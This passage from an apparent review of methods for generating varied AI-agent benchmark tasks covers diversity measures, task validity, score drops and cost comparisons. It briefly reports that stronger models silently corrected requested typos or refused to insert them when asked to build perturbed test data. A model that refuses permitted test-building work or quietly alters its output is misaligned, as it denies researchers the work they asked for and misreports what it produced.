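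TASTE draws each tool according to the two tools before it. It keeps counts of which tools followed which in plausible sequences and in implausible ones, and sets the probability of the next tool t by

P(t) ∝ (S⁺(t) / S⁻(t))ᵀ

S⁺ and S⁻ are the smoothed frequencies with which t follows the same two tools in plausible and implausible sequences, respectively. For example, changing a reservation after canceling it will be frequent only in implausible sequences, so TASTE learns to avoid it. The exponent T falls from 3 toward 1 during training, which makes the draws more varied.

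A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges whether each new sequence could solve a realistic request, and the verdict is used to update the counts. After 3,000 attempts, 86.7 percent of the sequences passed, compared with 6.7 percent for tools drawn at random and 16.7 percent when using counts from the original tasks without further training. These percentages are consistent with samples of 30. Because the sampler was trained and tested with the same kind of judge, they measure how well TASTE's sequences meet that judge's standard, not whether people would find them realistic.

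TASTE then draws 2,000 different sequences and groups them into clusters, one for each task the benchmark needs. It takes the most central sequence from each cluster, which avoids both near-duplicates and outliers.

For each chosen sequence, Gemini 3 Flash writes a user's request and the database records it needs. In one airline task, a customer moves a delayed flight to another day, asks which airports the airline serves, adds two bags to another booking and requests a $50 certificate for the delay. Code checks that the records exist and that the stored solution runs, and a model checks the task against the airline's policy.

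A solver agent then attempts the task. As hints, it gets the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some values missing, and it has to obtain those values from the simulated user or the database. TASTE accepts the task if the agent reaches the right final state.

Finally, Gemini 3 Pro makes the task harder without changing the correct calls. In the airline example, the customer now claims a higher membership level, insists on a credit card that isn't on file and demands 150 dollars. Gemini also adds a similar booking to the database, which the agent could change by mistake. The hinted solver also attempts this version. If the solver keeps failing, TASTE tries a milder version and then falls back on the original.

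### Measuring the diversity of solutions

Keren and colleagues use three main measures, all of which ignore wording and look only at the names of the tools.

The weighted edit distance is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one sequence of tool calls into another. Adding or removing a call has a weight of 1. Replacing a tool has a weight of 0.33 if both tools have a similar function, 0.66 if they only share a type, such as reading data, and 1 if one reads and the other writes. A payment that also requires a balance check is therefore at distance 1 from the simple payment.

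The share of unique n-grams, or type-token ratio, is the number of different runs of n consecutive tools divided by the total number of runs. Keren and colleagues average it over n from 2 to 6. Tool-frequency entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a tool's share of all calls, measures how evenly the tasks use the tools. Dividing it by log₂ of the number of tools puts it between 0 and 1.

A thousand payments with the same two calls have an average edit distance of 0. They contain a thousand pairs of consecutive tools but only one unique pair, so the share of unique pairs is 0.001. Their entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a single payment.

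The following table compares the stored solutions of the original tasks with those of the new ones.

| Measure | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sequences | 30 to 50 (of 50) | 75 to 114 (of 114) | 94 to 114 (of 114) |
| Weighted edit distance | 3.76 to 8.42 | 4.89 to 7.07 | 4.32 to 5.50 |
| Share of unique n-grams | 0.37 to 0.78 | 0.39 to 0.65 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
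| Average number of calls | 2.84 to 11.36 | 4.82 to 10.66 | 4.53 to 6.50 |

Edit distance rises partly because longer sequences have more calls that can differ. The distance divided by the average number of calls falls from 1.32 to 0.74 for airline tasks and from 1.01 to 0.66 for retail. The rise in unique n-grams is better evidence of variety, since longer sequences usually give patterns more chances to repeat.

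The stored solutions could also exaggerate the variety, because the checker tests only the final state, so an agent can skip calls that only read data. Keren and colleagues therefore also measured the shortest successful run for each task. Most of the gains remained, but in telecom the number of different sequences fell from 107 to 102.

Some of the variety comes from requests that few customers would make. In one retail task, the user asks for the list of product categories three times, explaining the last request by claiming to have closed the list by accident. The user repeats the request only because the sequence chosen for the task contains that call three times. Human authors, by contrast, write natural requests but keep reusing the same steps.

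### Which of the new tasks are valid

Keren and colleagues tested the hinted solver on original τ²-bench tasks, some of which other researchers had already found to be faulty. All of the airline tasks it accepted were valid, as were 97 percent of the retail tasks it accepted. But it also rejected 25 percent of the valid airline tasks and 17 percent of the valid retail tasks.

TASTE concludes that any task that passes the solver check is almost certainly valid, but this depends on how many of the tasks being checked are faulty. The test included only 17 faulty tasks, and the percentages imply that about two of them passed. If half of the newly written tasks that reached the solver were faulty, the same error rates would leave about 13 percent of the accepted tasks faulty. TASTE's other checks run first and may remove many of the faulty tasks, but the acceptance rate among new tasks isn't known.

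Hints can also hide ambiguity. If two people named Alice are in the contact list and a hint includes "Alice Moreno", the solver will pay the right one even though the request doesn't identify her. Its success shows that the agent can reach the stored result, but not that the request calls for it.

The results from ordinary agents are more reassuring, because each of 263 of the 278 tasks was solved without hints by at least one tested agent. The researchers read the other 15 and judged them all valid. But nobody outside the team reviewed the tasks, and the team didn't review a random sample of the solved ones. Ambiguous requests in those tasks could still cause some agents to fail unfairly.

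### Why the scores fell

Keren and colleagues tested 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated user in each of the three settings. Of the 33 scores, 31 fell, one stayed the same and one rose. The table gives the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the user.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% to 34% | 88% to 44% | 90% to 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% to 49% | 92% to 59% | 55% to 44% |
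| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% to 64% | 67% to 54% | 81% to 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% to 41% | 47% to 47% | 53% to 48% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% to 13% | 48% to 27% | 40% to 38% |

The largest relative drop for a single attempt was 74 percent, for Qwen-32B on airline tasks. The "up to 80%" in the paper's summary comes from a stricter measure, which requires success on all three attempts. The scores have no error bars, and they depend heavily on which model simulates the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored 34 percent on the new airline tasks with one user model and 56 percent with the other, so some of the failures may happen because the simulated users don't follow their complicated instructions.

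Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on the original benchmark often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. With GPT-5.2 simulating the user, Gemini 3 Flash's score on airline tasks fell from 82 to 56 percent. The objection is that the new tasks are harder, so a lower score on them doesn't show fragility. Their length alone could account for a drop of this size. An agent that handles each call correctly 95 percent of the time will complete 86 percent of tasks with 2.84 calls and 56 percent of tasks with 11.36.

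The ablations support the same conclusion. Scores averaged 30 percent lower on the longer half of the tasks than on the shorter half. When Gemini 3 Pro made tasks harder while keeping the correct calls, the success rates of two agents fell by 36 to 55 percent. The original and harder versions are closer to matched pairs, but they still differ in wording, database records and the user's behavior all at once.

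An extension to AppWorld most clearly separates the effect of new solutions from that of added difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.5 percent on 24 original tasks, 86 percent on 50 new tasks and 56 percent after TASTE made the new tasks harder. The other three agents scored higher on the new tasks than on the originals, and their scores also fell on the harder versions. New tool sequences alone apparently didn't hurt these agents' performance. The comparison is rough because the originals are a small, separate set and TASTE writes the first versions of its tasks to be unusually clear.

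The objection holds for the drops, but it doesn't reduce TASTE's value as a source of tasks. An evaluator could take its tasks from before the hardening step, treat each one as an original, and apply the same small change to all of them. This would increase the number of different solutions in the robustness test, whereas adding variants of one payment task with different amounts would not.

### Do models repeat themselves?

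Language models tend to reuse familiar ideas, even though they could write a different task every time. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reviews research that finds their output repetitive, although some newer studies that account for quality have more mixed results.

Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna directly for 100 airline tool sequences, and only 56 were different. TASTE produced 68 different sequences with the same lengths, and its share of unique n-grams was much higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.49. However, its average edit distance was only 5 percent greater, and direct prompting used the tools more evenly. The model apparently used many tools but kept combining them in the same ways. The researchers didn't check whether either set of sequences was plausible, which matters because random nonsense could score well on all of these measures.

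*Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) found more repetition in a different field, education. About 8 of the 50 tasks a model wrote from an ordinary prompt were distinct and useful by an automatic measure. A prompting method designed for diversity raised this to about 12. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that an agent free to choose its own tasks mostly picked common ones from its training data. The tasks varied most when the agent kept a record of earlier tasks and their outcomes.

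Filtering out duplicates helps only if the filter compares the right things. In *AgentMercury*, 8.3 percent of tasks had a near-duplicate, defined here as another task with a similarity above 0.99. Only 17 percent of these pairs came from the same environment, so searching within each environment would miss most of them. A filter based on text would also keep a hundred differently worded requests to pay Alice, even though they all have the same solution.

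Variants written by a language model can also share the same solution by design. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) uses a model to fill templates for phone tasks with new data and people, but its prompt requires the model to keep the apps and workflow the same. The model may supply more believable data than the random draw in an ordinary template, but it adds no new kind of solution.

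No study appears to have directly compared the diversity of template instances and model-written variants. The *TASTE* experiment compares two ways of generating sequences and includes no templates. A useful study would start from the same originals and produce equal numbers of valid variants by each method. It would then count the different tool sequences in successful runs and estimate r for both scores and drops. Model-written variants would almost certainly have more varied wording, but it is unclear whether a hundred of them contain more independent tests than a hundred template instances.

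## What variants cost, and how to divide the work between code and models

A finished template produces another instance for a fraction of a cent. With language-model rewriting, the evaluator pays for every rewrite and usually for someone to review it. Which method is cheaper depends on how many variants the evaluator needs and how many candidates fail review.

### The price of an accepted variant

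Evaluators pay for initial engineering, generation, review, upkeep and agent runs. Initial engineering is the work done before the first variant exists, such as writing templates, a wrapper or a rewriting prompt. Each candidate variant adds generation and review costs. Upkeep covers repairs after the tested software changes.

Rejected candidates cost as much as accepted ones. If generation costs g per candidate, review costs r, and the acceptance rate is a, the evaluator needs 1/a candidates on average for each accepted variant, which therefore costs

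(g + r) / a

Some pipelines limit the number of attempts. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (Akhond and Uddin, 2025) allows a model at most three rounds to produce a valid rewrite of a programming task. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a limit leaves some tasks without a variant but doesn't change the average cost of an accepted one. With three attempts and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, 0.8 percent of tasks would have no variant. In practice, some tasks are unsuitable for a given change, and a limit saves money by preventing further attempts at those.

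The acceptance rate also depends on how strict the reviewer is. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reusable programs for recurring computer tasks and uses language models to judge whether each program works. The judges accepted only 11 to 40 percent of the programs that later succeeded in all three test runs, which made the programs more expensive to build. A reviewer who rejects half of the good variants would roughly double the cost of each accepted one.

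Repairing a faulty candidate is cheaper than discarding it when the repair costs less than producing a new accepted variant. If a share f of candidates needs repair and each repair costs k, including a second review, a variant costs g + r + fk instead of (g + r)/a.

### A break-even case with invented prices

Suppose, using invented prices, that templates cost $3,000 to set up and $0.01 per variant. Rewriting costs $500 to set up and $5.40 per candidate, of which $0.40 pays for model calls and $5.00 for six minutes of a reviewer's time. If 80 percent of candidates are accepted, each accepted rewrite costs $5.40/0.8, or $6.75.

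For V variants, templates cost 3,000 + 0.01V and rewriting costs 500 + 6.75V. The costs are equal at V = 2,500/6.74, so templates are cheaper after about 371 variants. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this number.

| Assumption | Templates | Rewriting | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices as above | 3,000 + 0.01V | 500 + 6.75V | 371 |
| Nobody reviews the rewrites | 3,000 + 0.01V | 500 + 0.40V | 6,410 |
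| Old checkers need rebuilding for templates, for 5,000 dollars | 8,000 + 0.01V | 500 + 6.75V | 1,113 |
| Every rewritten candidate needs a new checker, for 10 dollars | 3,000 + 0.01V | 500 + 19.25V | 130 |

Rewriting looks cheap without review, but the faulty fifth of the candidates then stays in the benchmark and can create a false performance loss of about 20 percent.

The last row is the fairest comparison if the evaluator wants new amounts and recipients, because each rewritten request then needs its own checker. The first row compares different products, because the 6.75 dollars in it pays for a new wording of the same request, which an ordinary template can't write.

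Evaluators may never need 371 variants. Suppose they start from 20 tasks, and results on variants of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of tasks, 100 variants then give about as much information as 33 independent tasks, and 380 variants give as much as 38. For 100 variants, rewriting costs $1,175 and templates cost $3,001. Additional template instances are cheap, but that matters much less if they add so little information.

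### Repairs after an update

The amount of maintenance depends on the number of separately written checkers and reference solutions, not on the number of variants. If an update to the payment app renames a database column, an author repairs a template once and all its instances work again. Goal-preserving rewrites share the original task's checker, so one repair is enough for them too. But if a model wrote a separate checker for each of 371 variants, someone may have to repair all 371 checkers.

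Evaluators can avoid most repairs by freezing the software, as AndroidWorld does with fixed app versions, but the frozen apps gradually stop resembling the ones people use. Tests on real apps that keep updating stay current but need more repairs. *MOBILEGYM* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a minor update or an unexpected pop-up can break the checks in MobileBench-OL, a benchmark of everyday apps on physical phones.

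### The hours behind MobileGym

MobileGym is a simulated phone that runs in a web browser, with 28 apps modeled on real ones and 416 task templates. Wu and colleagues recorded how long people spent building it with coding agents, which are language models that write and run code.

A typical everyday app, such as one for messaging or payments, took three to four person-days. A small system app, such as a clock, usually took less than one. Together, the 28 apps took about 60 person-days, including the time people spent exploring the real apps and comparing them with the simulated ones.

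Adding tasks took much less time. One developer with coding agents added 30 in about eight hours, or 16 minutes per task. The developer chose a realistic need and specified the instruction, the parameters, the starting state and the expected outcome. The coding agents then wrote the template, the success conditions and a list of permitted changes. Automated tests covered success, failure, partial completion and unwanted side effects. Finally, a person carried out every task from start to finish.

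About 80 percent of the 30 tasks were usable after human review, and the other 20 percent needed another round with the coding agents. The developer repaired these tasks instead of discarding them, so the 80 percent isn't an acceptance rate in the formula's sense.

If a working day is eight hours, the apps took about 69 minutes of work per template, more than four times the 16 minutes a task took. An evaluator who already has suitable apps therefore avoids the largest part of the work. The 16-minute figure comes from late in the project, when the developer could reuse tested components, so the first tasks probably took longer. It is also an internal estimate of working time and excludes the cost of the coding agents' calls.

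The templates give more than 27,000 instances, an average of about 65 each, not counting templates with continuous parameters. That comes to about 15 seconds of task-writing per instance.

### Agent runs can cost more than the variants

In the tests by Suh and colleagues, an ordinary computer-use agent cost about 0.48 dollars per run on OSWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra and about 2.10 dollars with Claude Opus 5. In the invented case, producing the 371 variants costs about 3,000 dollars by either method, and running the Claude Opus 5 agent five times on each would cost about 3,900 dollars. Testing a second agent needs no new variants, but it needs another 1,855 runs. At 2.10 dollars per run, DigiWorld's 7,740 runs per model would cost about 16,000 dollars.

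Model prices also limit how often researchers repeat a test. Wu and colleagues ran open models four times on MobileGym's 256 test tasks, but because of the cost, they ran two of the three proprietary models only once and the third twice.

Environments also cost money to build and run. A MobileGym instance needs about 400 megabytes of memory, compared with about 4.5 gigabytes for an AndroidWorld emulator in the same researchers' measurements. One server ran 256 MobileGym instances at once and finished the whole test set in about six minutes. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate from GUI-Genesis of 28,000 dollars for 12,000 training runs on rented cloud phones, or about 2.33 dollars per run. At an assumed wage of 50 dollars an hour, the 60 person-days spent on MobileGym's apps would cost 24,000 dollars, as much as about 10,300 such runs. Building simulated apps can therefore save money on a large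 evaluation, but rarely on a small one.

Wu and colleagues estimate that using GPT-5.4 to judge one run of each of the 256 tasks would cost about 23 dollars, or 9 cents per run. Its errors are a bigger problem than the cost. It misjudged 12 of 118 runs on a real phone, which is a large error rate when measuring a drop of a few points. The main benefit of a checker written in code is therefore accuracy.

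### Assigning each change to code or a model

*AgentRobustBench* assigns each kind of change to the method that seems to suit it. Zhou and colleagues made 3,522 perturbed samples from 199 tool-calling requests. About a third of the samples (1,194) needed no generation, because the test program runs the original request and answers the agent's first tool call with one of six fixed error messages, such as a timeout.

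Fixed code also adds decoys, such as a second tool called "AddAgenda" with the wrong parameters. When a rule abbreviates the correct tool's name, the code also updates the expected answer. A person can review such a rule once and then spot-check its results.

Models write the paraphrases, the typos and the descriptions of new tools that are related to the right tool but do something else. Using a model to write typos is questionable. Zhou and colleagues used the older GPT-4o mini because stronger models tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to make them. The prompt prohibited changes to proper nouns, but one audited sample still misspelled the names of a patient and a doctor. A few lines of code could swap letters at no cost and skip every name on a list, although the typos might look less natural.

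In the audit, GPT-5.4 graded 196 pairs of original and changed text from 1 to 5 for sameness of meaning. A 3 means that a parameter or constraint has become ambiguous, which can change the correct tool call. No pair scored below 3, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the changes preserve intent, but four scored 3. Three of those four were among the 46 rewritten parameter descriptions. In one, "standard deviation" had become "variance measure", which is a different quantity. With a limited budget, it would make sense to have people read all the parameter descriptions and only a sample of the rest.

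A change that is easy to generate can still require careful thought about the checker. One of the six error messages is for invalid or expired credentials. An agent that receives it gets credit only if it then makes the correct tool call, so an agent that asks the user for new credentials scores zero, although many users would prefer to be asked.

### When a model proposes and code rejects

Suh and colleagues needed variants of OSWorld's fixed tasks to train and test their reusable programs. In a single call, a language model reads a task's instruction, setup and checker, decides which kinds of variant the task allows, and proposes up to three of each kind.

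For a parameter variant, the model changes values in the instruction and the matching constants in the checker. If OSWorld had the payment task, the model might replace "50 dollars to Alice" with "80 dollars to Bob" and make the same substitutions in the checker. A fixed program then rejects the variant if the instruction hasn't changed, or if the checker uses a different scoring function or still compares a changed result with the original reference file. People review the remaining variants.

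These rules cost almost nothing to run and reduce the number of bad candidates that reach a paid reviewer. But none of the three would catch a request for 80 dollars whose checker still tests for 50. The evaluator could prevent this mistake, as a template does, by having the model propose only the values and letting code insert them into both the instruction and the checker.

The original checkers also limit what a model can do. Of 332 feasible OSWorld tasks, all allowed variants with a different starting state, but only 93 allowed new parameters. In 161 of the other 239 tasks, the checker compares the result with a fixed reference file that the researchers couldn't regenerate. More attempts or a better model wouldn't help with those tasks, because someone has to produce a new reference file for each new set of values.

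To create a variant with a different starting state, the model keeps the instruction the same and writes a setup step, such as closing the spreadsheet window. A computer-use agent carries out this step before the test. Using an agent for such a simple step is expensive, and the result may differ from run to run, so an evaluator should save the prepared state and reuse it, or write the step in code.

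Akhond and Uddin also use code to reject incorrect model output, though their aim is to help models write better programs, not to test robustness. Models changed the inputs and expected outputs of existing software tests, and 75.5 to 93.1 percent of the new tests were correct, depending on the model and the set of problems. Running each new test against a known correct program exposes the wrong ones, so review costs almost nothing. At 75.5 percent, discarding the wrong tests raises the generation cost per correct test by about a third.

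Simple changes can avoid even that expense, because fixed code can reorder the inputs and run the correct program to get the expected output, without calling a model or having to reject any variants. Rewritten problem descriptions are harder to check because they can't be run. Akhond and Uddin check them with a small similarity model, partly to depend less on large language models. This kind of filter costs little to run, but Shahriyar and colleagues found it unreliable.

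### Writing a generator once

An evaluator can ask a model for a program that generates the 371 payment variants instead of asking for each variant. MobileGym's coding agents do this when they turn a developer's description into a template with a checker. At the invented wage of 50 dollars an hour, the 16 minutes of human work per template cost about 13 dollars, as much as two accepted rewrites in the break-even case. A model-written generator could therefore pay for itself after a few variants, once the apps and shared components exist.

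Suh and colleagues measured a similar saving for programs that carry out tasks. If writing a program costs C and each run costs c₁, compared with c₂ for an ordinary agent, the program pays for itself after C/(c₂ − c₁) runs. With GPT-5.6 Terra on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific desktop software, this is 2.03/(0.081 − 0.0054), or about 27 runs. Across their four combinations of model and benchmark, the break-even point ranged from 3 to 27 runs. The same reasoning applies to programs that generate variants, but with different numbers.

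A generator also makes review easier. A person can read the code once, and a program can then run the usual checker tests on every permitted value. Reproducing an instance doesn't require calling the model again, so the generator still works after the company withdraws the model.

The risk of using generators is that one mistake affects many variants. If 2 percent of 371 separately written variants are faulty, about seven of them give wrong results. If each of 20 generators has a 2 percent chance of a fault, there is a 67 percent chance that none is faulty, but one faulty generator spoils 5 percent of the benchmark. Fixing that generator repairs all its instances at once, whereas someone has to find the seven separate faults one by one.

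Model-written code may also hard-code a value that it should read from a parameter. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, programs that read changing values from the request worked on new instances much more often than programs that kept values from training. A near-miss test would reveal this fault, for example in a generator that produces a task requiring 80 dollars but always checks for 50.

Long tasks are harder to put into code. On OSWorld-V2, whose tasks take skilled people more than an hour on average, the programs averaged 970 lines and fully solved 16.8 percent of tasks in all three runs, while the ordinary agent solved 22.4 percent. Generators for such long tasks could have similar problems, because they have to prepare and check many more details.

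A generator can still use wording that a model wrote. MobileGym's harder tasks have two or three phrasings each, and the code combines them with the sampled values. Three phrasings and 65 sets of values produce 195 instances, but a reviewer has only three sentences to read. The reviewer should also try each phrasing with several values, because "Could you get 50 bucks over to Alice?" sounds natural but the same request for "49.37 bucks" does not.
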